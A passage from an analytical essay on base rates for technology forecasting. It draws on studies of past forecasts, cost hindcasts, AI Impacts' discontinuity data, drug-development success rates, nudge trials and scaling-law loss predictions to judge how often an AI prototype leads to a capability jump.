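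The statistics do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats guessing. The experts' hit rate in this comparison was 17%, below the 21% for guessing. The test checked whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, and the lack of a significant result does not show that a method was better. Scenarios, models and trend analysis did clearly exceed 21%, but they beat guessing only if one accepts that figure as the baseline.

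### Muehlhauser's doubts and Karnofsky's reply

Muehlhauser does not accept this baseline or the one in the study by Fye et al. After searching for studies that score past technology forecasts and commissioning one himself, he concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from them. Besides vague wording and missing baselines, he points out that forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Without those, a 50% hit rate is impossible to interpret, because it would be excellent calibration for someone who claimed 50% confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90%. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their work. And because forecasters were not randomly assigned to methods, a difference in accuracy between two methods may have some other cause.

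He would prefer experiments that compare several forecasting methods on the same precisely worded questions. Such experiments take at least ten years to produce a result for long-range forecasts.

Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote his reply, agrees that there is no clear benchmark, so he asks readers to judge the predictions for themselves. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. Karnofsky finds these predictions impressive for a writer who was probably guessing without much research. He says that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that the common mistake is to present them with too much confidence, which he distinguishes from having no foresight.

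Karnofsky wants to defend the idea that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. This only requires long-range forecasts to be good enough to take seriously, and the results for Asimov and Clarke give him some support. Estimating whether a prototype has a 10% or a 50% chance of a capability jump requires more precise evidence, so Muehlhauser's objections matter much more there. Karnofsky's 40 to 50% hit rate depends on which predictions the writers happened to make. If Asimov had added 20 obvious ones, his hit rate would have risen from 44% to about 60% without any improvement in his foresight.

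### What the collections show about prototypes

Getting a base rate for prototypes from these collections requires knowing whether a working demonstration of the technology existed when the forecaster wrote, and few graders recorded anything like this.

The study for the Department of Defense came closest. New Space Economy lists technology maturity among the study's nine attributes, and Fye et al. found no significant effect of maturity on accuracy. This weakly suggests that forecasts about more mature technologies are not much more accurate than others. But a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 300, and a maturity rating may not distinguish a first demonstration from a product already on sale. Mullins's follow-up recorded six attributes, which did not include maturity. Arb's difficulty scale accounts for whether a prediction followed an existing trend, but a technology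 can have a working prototype before there is a trend.

The definition of a hit is also a problem. Mullins explains that a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as realised, because someone had built one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 does not. The first forecast predicts only a prototype, whereas a scaling analogy starts from an existing prototype. A hit rate that pools both kinds of forecast measures neither how often predicted prototypes get built nor how often technologies become commonplace.

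The collections also don't test forecasting by analogy, the kind of reasoning behind the label "GPT-1". Mullins reports separate hit rates for trends, models, scenarios and expert judgement, but none for analogies. Forecasting by analogy is an established method, and the National Research Council describes a careful version of it. At least five experts each list as many similar past cases as they can and rate how similar each case is. An administrator then turns the ratings into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance. The GPT-1 comparison uses a single case and has no such rule.

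The best- and worst-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list suggest that a better record might include what had already been demonstrated when each forecast was made. The four best-rated forecasts all built on computers, lasers or communications satellites, which already worked in 1967. But two of the four worst-rated also built on things that had worked. One was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, which the United States had tested in 1962 by blasting a huge crater in the Nevada desert. The other was cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles, and American test missiles had intercepted target warheads over the Pacific that same year. The remaining two, both forecasts of human hibernation, had no demonstration behind them.

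These six cases are the extremes from a list of 100, so their four successes don't give a base rate. A historian could do the same for the whole list. Mullins's forecasts are also available in a spreadsheet, which would need only one more column to record whether anyone had already made the technology work.

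## Long-run data on technologies: trends and sudden jumps

Measured records of cost and performance avoid most of the grading problems in collections of written forecasts. A price is a number, so researchers can score a prediction about it without judging whether it was partly right. They can also produce thousands of test forecasts from old records by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the early years of data and comparing them with what happened later.

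Forecasters can use these records to estimate how steadily technologies improve and how often one jumps far ahead of its trend. But most of the records start when a technology was already in use, so they provide limited evidence about prototypes.

### How far a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran 6,391 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, on the costs of 53 technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They treated each cost record as a random walk with drift:

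y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A negative μ means the technology is getting cheaper. Shocks have permanent effects in this model. If a shortage raises the price of polystyrene one year, the forecaster expects the usual decline to resume from the new, higher price.

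To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and extended that average τ years into the future. The forecast can miss because new shocks arrive every year, which adds τK² to the variance of the error. It can also miss because the forecaster misjudged the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and over τ years a mistake in the slope grows τ-fold, so its variance grows τ²-fold. Adding the two parts gives

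variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The cost of transistors, for example, fell by an average of 39% a year, with K = 0.24. The typical error given below is one standard deviation, expressed as a factor above or below the forecast cost.

| Past yearly changes used | Variance, 2 years ahead | Variance, 10 years ahead | Typical error for transistors, 2 years | Typical error for transistors, 10 years |
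|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 4K² | 60K² | 1.6 times | 6.4 times |
| m = 5 | 2.8K² | 30K² | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| No limit | 2K² | 10K² | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

A short data history makes ten-year forecasts much less accurate but has little effect on two-year forecasts. If transistors get 39% cheaper each year, they become about 148 times cheaper in ten years. When that forecast is based on five past changes, the one-standard-deviation range is 40 to 550 times cheaper. With two past changes, the range is 23 to 950 times, and five sixths of the variance comes from misjudging the drift.

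The table also understates the error of forecasts from short histories, because it assumes that the forecaster already knows K. Usually she has to estimate K from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond show that this increases the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5. The formula only works when m is greater than 3. For m = 2 the expected squared error has no finite value, because two yearly changes can happen to be almost equal, which makes a volatile technology look steady.

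Actual squared errors were about twice as large again, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this tendency, and with a value of 0.63 the model matched the errors at all 20 horizons to within sampling error. However, they chose that value to fit those same errors, and the estimates for individual technologies averaged only 0.25. The fit is still some evidence for the model, since a single parameter could easily have failed to match all 20 horizons.

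The hindcasts support extending existing trends. Errors shrank as m rose to 16, roughly as expected if drifts are stable. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but at longer horizons progress was slightly slower than predicted.

But Farmer and Lafond had first dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. The original 66 technologies were chosen mainly because data existed, and the 53 that remained are 80% of them, which is a rough base rate for a technology getting cheaper at all.

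Solar and nuclear power show that an early demonstration is a poor guide to the trend that follows. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. At that point, forecasters had no price trend to extrapolate for either technology. By 2013, the price of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive.

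A new prototype is in the same position because it has no record of yearly changes. With m = 0, the formula gives an infinite variance unless the forecaster uses a drift estimated from another technology, as the scaling analogy does with the GPT models.

The base rate depends heavily on which technologies are in the reference class. The costs of hard disks, transistors, memory chips, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell by at least 30% a year, or about two thirds in three years. None of the other 48 technologies, most of them chemicals, got cheaper by more than about 11% a year, or 30% in three years. If a fall of two thirds in three years counts as a capability jump, the base rate is 5 in 53, or 9%. But those five include all four technologies that Farmer and Lafond classify as hardware, so the base rate for hardware alone is 100%.

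Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (on the logarithmic scale), so the technologies that improved fastest were also the hardest to forecast. A forecast that assumes a fast drift based on these data should therefore also assume a large K.

### Does progress depend on time or on production?

In Farmer and Lafond's model, improvement depends on how many years pass, whereas people who compare a robot to GPT-1 usually expect it to come from scale. Wright's law, an older rule for manufactured goods that dates to a 1936 study of aircraft costs, is closer to that idea. It holds that the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

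*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law on 51 products and found it about as accurate as a simple time trend. The test somewhat favored Wright's law because the hindcasts used actual later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

Wright's law and the time trend perform similarly because the production of most goods grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. Suppose a product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every year. Its cost then also falls by 20% a year, and we can't tell from the record whether time or production was responsible. The two predictions differ only once production growth changes. If doubling starts to take two years instead of one, Wright's law predicts a 36% fall in cost over the next four years, while the time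 trend still predicts 59%.

The same ambiguity affects the GPT record. "As much progress as GPT-1 made in two years" could mean the progress expected from two years of work or from a 4,500-fold increase in compute. A robotics company that can afford only a tenfold increase will get very different forecasts from these two readings.

Lafond and colleagues point out that Wright's law can guide a decision to produce more only if production causes costs to fall. Causation can also run the other way, since a lower price attracts buyers and so raises production. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved significantly before much production experience had accumulated. This is encouraging for prototypes, which have almost no production experience, but it also means Wright's law may not describe their early progress.

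### Jumps worth a century of progress

Extending a trend works badly if technologies often jump far above it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps because of the dispute over whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

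AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800, a gain that would normally have taken 100 years. Only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend and was not a stray point in patchy data.

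| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps, with some causing jumps in more than one trend. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German First World War gun that could shell Paris from 75 miles away), the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The trends averaged one of these jumps per thousand years. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

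AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The group collected around 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then searched for measures that might show a jump. A random set of trends would therefore probably contain fewer jumps. The bound is loose partly because the researchers covered only a limited period of some trends and may have missed jumps outside it.

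The count also depends on which curve the researchers use as the trend. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in, fit an accelerating curve better. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the ship was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

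In AI, a forecast also depends heavily on whether it uses the yearly rate or the rate per data point. If a benchmark gets 20 new records in two years, the yearly rate gives a 0.2% chance of a large, robust jump in that time, while the rate of 1.4% per data point gives about 25%. Many of the historical trends had decades between records, so neither rate transfers easily to a field with a new record every month.

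AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in either of its two AI trends. One was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, although that trend was based on two years of earlier results. The other was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Grace describes this trend as so smooth that a program four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out.

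These results are weaker evidence against capability jumps than they may seem. AlexNet mattered a great deal without departing far from the trend, because it convinced many researchers to switch to neural networks. A steady trend can also change what people can do within a few years. If transistors get 39% cheaper every year, they are about 4.5 times cheaper after three years.

Jumps were much more common in trends that measured a product feature, such as the size of a ship, than in other trends. Grace counts an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features and 0.7 for everything else. None of the large jumps occurred in the six trends that measured roughly how well a product did its main job. One possible reason is that engineers can push a single feature to an extreme by sacrificing the others. The steamship *Great Eastern* was enormous, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money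 for years. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 times higher than the previous record, but the shells were small and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. A forecaster who measures how well an AI system meets its users' needs should therefore expect fewer jumps than one who measures its most impressive feature.

Large jumps sometimes mark the start of faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, before the late 1980s, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers discovered a new family of superconductors, whose first member was only modestly ahead of the trend. A year later another member passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Advocates of the scaling analogy hope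 for this pattern, although here the cause was a search through similar materials and not an increase in scale.

The relation is less reliable in the other direction, from jumps to changes in growth. Of the 20 trends that had a jump of some kind, at least six had jumps without a matching change in growth. For example, the *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it took about 40 years for anyone to build a larger ship. Grace describes the link between jumps and growth rates as a quick observation that needs checking.

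### A less selected sample

AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, so its results cannot be used to estimate what share of all technologies have one. Nuño Sempere tried to estimate it using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which other people had compiled for other reasons. He judged each technology mostly by reading its entry, and concluded that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the certain or possible jumps as "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

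Sempere's method is a better way to choose cases but a much looser way to measure them. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the same process. Sempere's 24% is the share of technologies that look like strong candidates, and AI Impacts' 32% (12 of 38 trends) is the share of strong candidates in which measurement confirmed a large, robust jump. Of the eight technologies that both projects covered, Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had confirmed three.

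Three sevenths of 24% is about 10%. Sempere got a similar figure for large, robust jumps by assuming that a third of his 12 would hold up under closer study. According to the reply, a broad category such as robotics contains many separate technologies, so the rate for any one of them should be lower.

Sempere also looked at how long the jumps took. Excluding printing, whose history is much longer, the average wait was 88 years, counted from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever was later. That is about a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at all. If only 10% of technologies do, the overall rate is 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts found. The exact agreement must be partly luck, given how much judgement went into both numbers. For prototypes, the individual waits are more informative than the average. The shortest was 13 years, so they give little support to a forecast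 of a jump within three years.

### Small steps in electronic components

A newer dataset seems to contradict the idea that jumps are rare. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each capability, such as a memory chip's clock speed, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached each year and defined the frontier as the highest such level to date. They counted an advance whenever the frontier rose by a factor of more than about 1.26 from one usable year of data to the next.

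Across 29 hand-picked capabilities, there were 63 episodes of advance, each lasting one or more consecutive years. Of these, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. Over the three years beginning with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the gain. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. AI Impacts' rate for large, robust jumps is about a hundred times lower.

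The two rates are compatible because the thresholds are so far apart. How far depends on how fast a technology normally improves:

| Usual improvement per year | A 1.26-fold advance is worth | A century of progress is |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 12 years | 7-fold |
| 10% | 2.4 years | about 14,000-fold |
| 40% | 8 months | about 400 trillion-fold |

A component that improves by 40% a year would make an "advance" every year at its normal pace. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement overnight would equal only about 20 years of progress, far short of AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump. Many measures of AI improve quickly, so the absence of jumps equal to a century of progress is very weak evidence about whether large gains are likely.

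M'Hamdi and Jeong interpret the single-year episodes as a sign that progress comes in bursts separated by quiet periods. I don't think the 77.8% figure alone supports this. If every capability had an 11% chance of an advance each year, independently of the year before, 89% of episodes would last one year. Chance alone would produce a share below 77.8% only if the yearly rate among the 29 hand-picked capabilities were above 22%. The 79% share is also high partly because every three-year window starts with a year chosen for its large gain.

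Their forecasting test is more useful for judging prototypes. They first predicted advances from four facts about the frontier's history, such as how much it had risen recently and how long ago the last advance was. Then they added 20 indicators of the surrounding market, including competition among manufacturers and changes in the range of products on offer. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen year with an advance above a randomly chosen year without one (0.5 is guessing). Adding the market indicators lowered AUC by an average of 0.042 and made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years.

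The fuller model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 30 to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. M'Hamdi and Jeong note that they had no data on prices, sales or what buyers needed, any of which might have helped. But in their data, having many companies in a field was not a useful sign that the next advance was close.

### Why the counts leave out first successes

AI Impacts does not count a measure's first rise above zero as a jump. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) explains why, using a brand of scooter as an example. On the first day of production, the number of these scooters goes from zero to one. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, this step equals infinitely many years of progress at that rate. Every measure that starts at zero has one such step,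 and including them all would hide how rare jumps are in progress already under way. Sempere did count some first successes, such as the Wright brothers' flight, so his jumps are harder to compare with AI Impacts'.

The rate of 0.001 a year is no reason to doubt that a new prototype works, since a prototype is itself a first success. The rate is also a poor guide to what happens next, because AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. If a robot folds 1% of shirts in its first year and 90% in its second, the second result can't count as a jump. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts mostly needed six years of costs before the first forecast, and their solar record starts around 1980, more than 20 years after solar cells first powered a satellite. M'Hamdi and Jeong required at least eight years with 40 or more products in each. All three studies therefore have little or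 no data on the first few years after a prototype, the period the scaling analogy is about.

AI Impacts offers a partial answer to this problem. If a new technology does something important, people were probably already pursuing the same goal by other means, so an older and broader measure should jump too. The first transatlantic telegraph cable is an example. It was very much a prototype, since it failed after about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. Yet it put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend set by ships. Ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

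But a broader measure reflects a new technology only once it overtakes the old one. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Grace estimates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. It could not fly nearly that far, so planes had no effect on the record for crossing speed until 1919, when one crossed nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump in the record that year combined 16 years of improvements to planes.

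The first intercontinental missile followed the same pattern in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace suggests that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted this. The equivalent measure for a folding robot would be its error rate, which could fall for years before the robot was useful to any commercial laundry.

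## Follow-up studies of promising results in medicine and public policy

Long-run records of cost and performance mostly begin years after the first prototype. Medicine has better data on this early period, because researchers have gone back to promising results from decades ago and traced what became of each one. Economists have done similar work on government programmes, but there is no equivalent study for AI.

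These studies measure how often an early success led to a treatment that people used, or how large an effect was at scale, but not how much the treatments or policies later improved. So if 5% of promising medical discoveries become licensed treatments, it doesn't follow that 5% of AI prototypes make a capability jump. The studies do show how often early successes fail later, and some of the reasons.

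### A hundred promising discoveries

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) followed up 101 articles published in six major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly stated that its finding could lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. The study checked how far each finding had progressed by October 2002.

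| Stage reached | Findings | Share of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one randomised trial with a positive result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| In wide use | 1 | 1% |

The list included articles based on what they claimed at the time, which avoids selection bias. The same method would work for AI. Someone could take every 2016 paper from the main machine-learning conferences that announced a first working system and check which of those systems led to anything people use today.

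With only 101 cases the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share licensed runs from about 2% to 11%.

Most of the findings (74 of the 101) had no published randomised trial, meaning one that assigns people to the treatment or a comparison group by chance. Of the other 27, 19 (70%) had at least one positive trial, although treatments tested in several trials had more chances to get one. Some of the findings without a trial might have worked, so the 5% rate doesn't mean that 95% of the findings were wrong.

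Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of human testing. When the original article had an author in industry, findings moved to human testing about eight times faster (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). This fits the history of the GPT models, which OpenAI's backer was willing to fund before they were useful. But companies may also have picked the findings that already looked best, in which case their funding was only part of the cause.

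Findings that had led to no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one afterwards. A similar cut-off for AI would let forecasters start counting prototypes that have made no jump as failures, even if engineers are still working on them. The cut-off for AI is probably shorter, but forecasters would need AI data to estimate it.

Stronger early results may not make a treatment more likely to advance. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, a 2006 review, cites a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals, in which those that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage by about as much as those that did not. It is also unclear why so few findings succeed. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies*, a 2020 plan for repeating the count on articles from 1995 to 2015, notes that nobody had tested the usual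 explanations, such as poor experimental design and unsuitable animals, against data.

A newer, narrower review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026), followed up 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rats, mice and other small animals. About 20% of the studies led to human trials. Among 83 drugs with a known outcome, only three (3.6%) won approval as new treatments for the injury studied. All 83 came from studies that had led to human trials, so the success rate for all new treatments tested in animals is probably even lower, although the review presents 3.6% as that rate.

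### From first human trial to approval

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and phase 3 tests it in larger groups and against alternatives. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reconstructs 41,040 industry programmes between 2000 and 2015, counting each drug-disease pair as one programme. It estimates that 13.8% of programmes entering phase 1 lead to approval.

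That figure depends heavily on the counting method. Wong and colleagues traced each programme from phase to phase. If their data showed a phase 3 trial but no phase 2 trial, they assumed that the drug had passed phase 2. Earlier studies calculated the share of observed programmes that passed each phase and multiplied those shares. On the same data, the older method gives 6.9%, half as much.

The rates also vary about tenfold between disease areas:

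| Disease area | All programmes | Lead use of each drug only |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for infectious disease | 33.4% | 31.6% |
| Eye disease | 32.6% | 30.7% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| Metabolic and hormonal disease | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| Central nervous system | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Cancer | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| All areas | 13.8% | 21.6% |

The success rate for cancer drugs more than triples if each drug counts only once, for its lead use. Companies often try one drug against several diseases, and a drug that succeeds against one of five cancers has a success rate of 20% per programme but 100% per drug. Forecasters face the same choice between counting by task and counting by model when people try a general AI model on fifty tasks. Predicting whether the model will become useful for at least one task requires a different base rate from predicting whether it will become useful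 for the task in the demonstration.

More recent counts are lower. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of programmes that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023, using figures from the data vendor Citeline. Multiplying them gives the chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

or 6.7%. The fair comparison is not with 13.8% but with earlier results from the same kind of multiplication, which were 10.4% for 2003–2011 and 9.6% for 2006–2015. The biggest obstacle is phase 2, which only 28% of programmes pass. By then a drug has worked in the laboratory and proved safe enough to continue, but phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether it helps patients. An AI prototype that works in its developers' own demonstrations has not yet passed the equivalent test.

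Over a longer period, the success rate rose and then fell back to about where it started. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined 25 publications in *Need for NAMs* and found that on average about 10% of drugs entering human trials succeeded in the 1960s, 20% in the 1980s and 9% in the 2010s. Several of the authors belong to organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict poorly. But Norstella's figures also show a decline.

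Drug science can advance over fifty years even if the success rate stays flat. Norstella attributes the recent fall partly to companies taking on harder diseases and partly to competition, which leads them to drop drugs that are unlikely to be the first or best of their kind. The base rate for AI prototypes could stay flat for similar reasons, since developers will build new prototypes for harder tasks once they have solved the easier ones.

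Even an approved drug may not reach many patients. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011. In their first ten years, only 49% appeared in a ranking of the top 3,000 drugs. Some of the others treat rare diseases, so low sales don't always mean failure.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Drug studies mostly record whether a treatment succeeded, while research on nudges measures how large an effect remains at scale. A nudge is an attempt to change behaviour without bans or significant financial incentives, for example by sending a reminder or simplifying a form. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with those run by two "nudge units" that work with American federal agencies and cities.

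| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average gain in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Gain relative to people who got no nudge | 33.4% | 8.0% |

The gain in government was about a sixth as large in percentage points and a quarter as large in relative terms. The nudge units recorded every trial they ran, so selective publication does not affect their average.

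Selective publication inflates published effects most when trials are small. According to the 2020 working paper version of *RCTs to Scale*, a typical journal trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points. That implies a standard error of about 2.25 points (6.3 divided by 2.8), so a result had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect of every nudge were 1.4 points, only about 9% of these trials would find a significant gain, and the average gain in those trials would be about 5.5 points. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about four times the true effect, even if every trial were reported honestly.

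The journals were not quite that selective, but DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result had only about a 10% chance of publication. Correcting for this lowered the average journal effect from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. The working paper concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap between journals and government. The final version revised this to about 70%, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

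Most of the apparent loss at scale therefore came from the published estimates being too high. The government trials also did not repeat the academic ones, so the comparison cannot show how much any particular nudge's effect shrank between pilot and full use.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the nudge units was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. People who worked with nudges for a living were much closer, with a median of 1.95 points, plausibly because they had seen ordinary results as well as the published successes that most forecasters knew. Someone who knows AI prototypes mainly through papers and launch videos is in the same position as most of those forecasters.

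### How far the same problems affect software

Selective reporting may be worse in AI than in medicine, because retries are so cheap. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* uses a simple formula for the value of repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

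About 2% of biological drug targets lead to a licensed treatment, so the industry would need to try 114 targets for a 90% chance of one success, which takes many years and a great deal of money. But a robotics team can film twenty attempts in an afternoon. If its robot folds a shirt correctly 10% of the time, the team has an 88% chance of getting at least one good video. A viewer can't tell this robot from one that succeeds every time unless the team also publishes the number of attempts.

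Retries can also make a weak system useful. If a program writes correct code in one attempt out of ten, and an automatic test reliably identifies correct code, twenty attempts will usually produce a working version. Drug companies can't make repeated attempts like this with patients. The estimate for code, however, assumes that attempts fail independently. Companies started 1,120 programmes for Alzheimer's disease between 1995 and 2014, and if many of them relied on the same mistaken theory, those programmes would have failed together. Similarly, a model that misinterprets a task may get it wrong twenty times in a row. Retries also help much less when each failure does damage, such as breaking a plate.

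Favourable test conditions are in some ways a smaller problem for software, because a company can give its millionth user the same model that it tested. In public policy, the treatment itself can change at scale, as when a government that can't afford home visits sends letters instead. A software company may still run a cheaper version or restrict what the model can do, much as the nudge units reported stricter institutional constraints than academics did. Copying software helps less with robots, because their motors wear out and every kitchen is different. New AI training methods can also lose some of their advantage when researchers apply them to larger models.

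An intervention can be copied exactly and still fail if it was first tested on unrepresentative subjects. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, most often because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. People differ from laboratory animals, and patients differ from one another. In data from Wong and colleagues, programmes that used biological markers to choose suitable patients had a 10.3% chance of approval, compared with 5.5% for the others. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines a related factor, how motivated people were before the nudge.

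In a software test, the tasks correspond to the subjects in a trial. If developers test a program on short, tidy problems and customers bring long, messy ones, every copy will fail in the same way. Outsiders with access to the program can collect a few hundred real tasks and measure its success rate in days, whereas a phase 2 trial in medicine can take years.

The largest difference between drugs and AI prototypes is that a drug's molecule stays fixed during its trials, and if it fails, the company has to start again with another. AI developers can retrain a prototype after each failure, so drug approval rates are probably too pessimistic for predicting whether a line of AI work will eventually succeed. The 101 discoveries are a closer comparison, because other scientists could build on each finding for twenty years. Only five led to a licensed treatment in that time, but treatments need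 human trials and a regulator's approval, which most software does not.

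## Experiments that predict large language models from small ones

Developers of language models can train much smaller models and extrapolate from them to predict part of the outcome of a large training run before they pay for it. OpenAI has done this across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which is more than the increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3. These predictions work well for loss but are less reliable for particular abilities, and researchers disagree about how many abilities they work for.

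### How to make a prediction

Developers usually work in four steps:

1. They train a "ladder" of small models with the same design and the same kind of text, varying the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D.
2. They measure each model's final loss L and find the constants E, A, B, α and β for which the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β fits the measurements best.
3. They put the N and D of the planned large model into the formula.
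4. They train the large model and compare its loss with the prediction.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) proposed this formula and fitted it to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

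Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants again. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, this gives

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530

Now suppose a developer wants to use 1,000 times as much compute and divides the increase equally between size and data. Since C = 6ND, each grows by the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times. The large model has 32 billion parameters and 632 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is

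1.817 + 0.107 + 0.101 = 2.025

The reducible loss, meaning the part above E, falls from 0.713 to 0.208.

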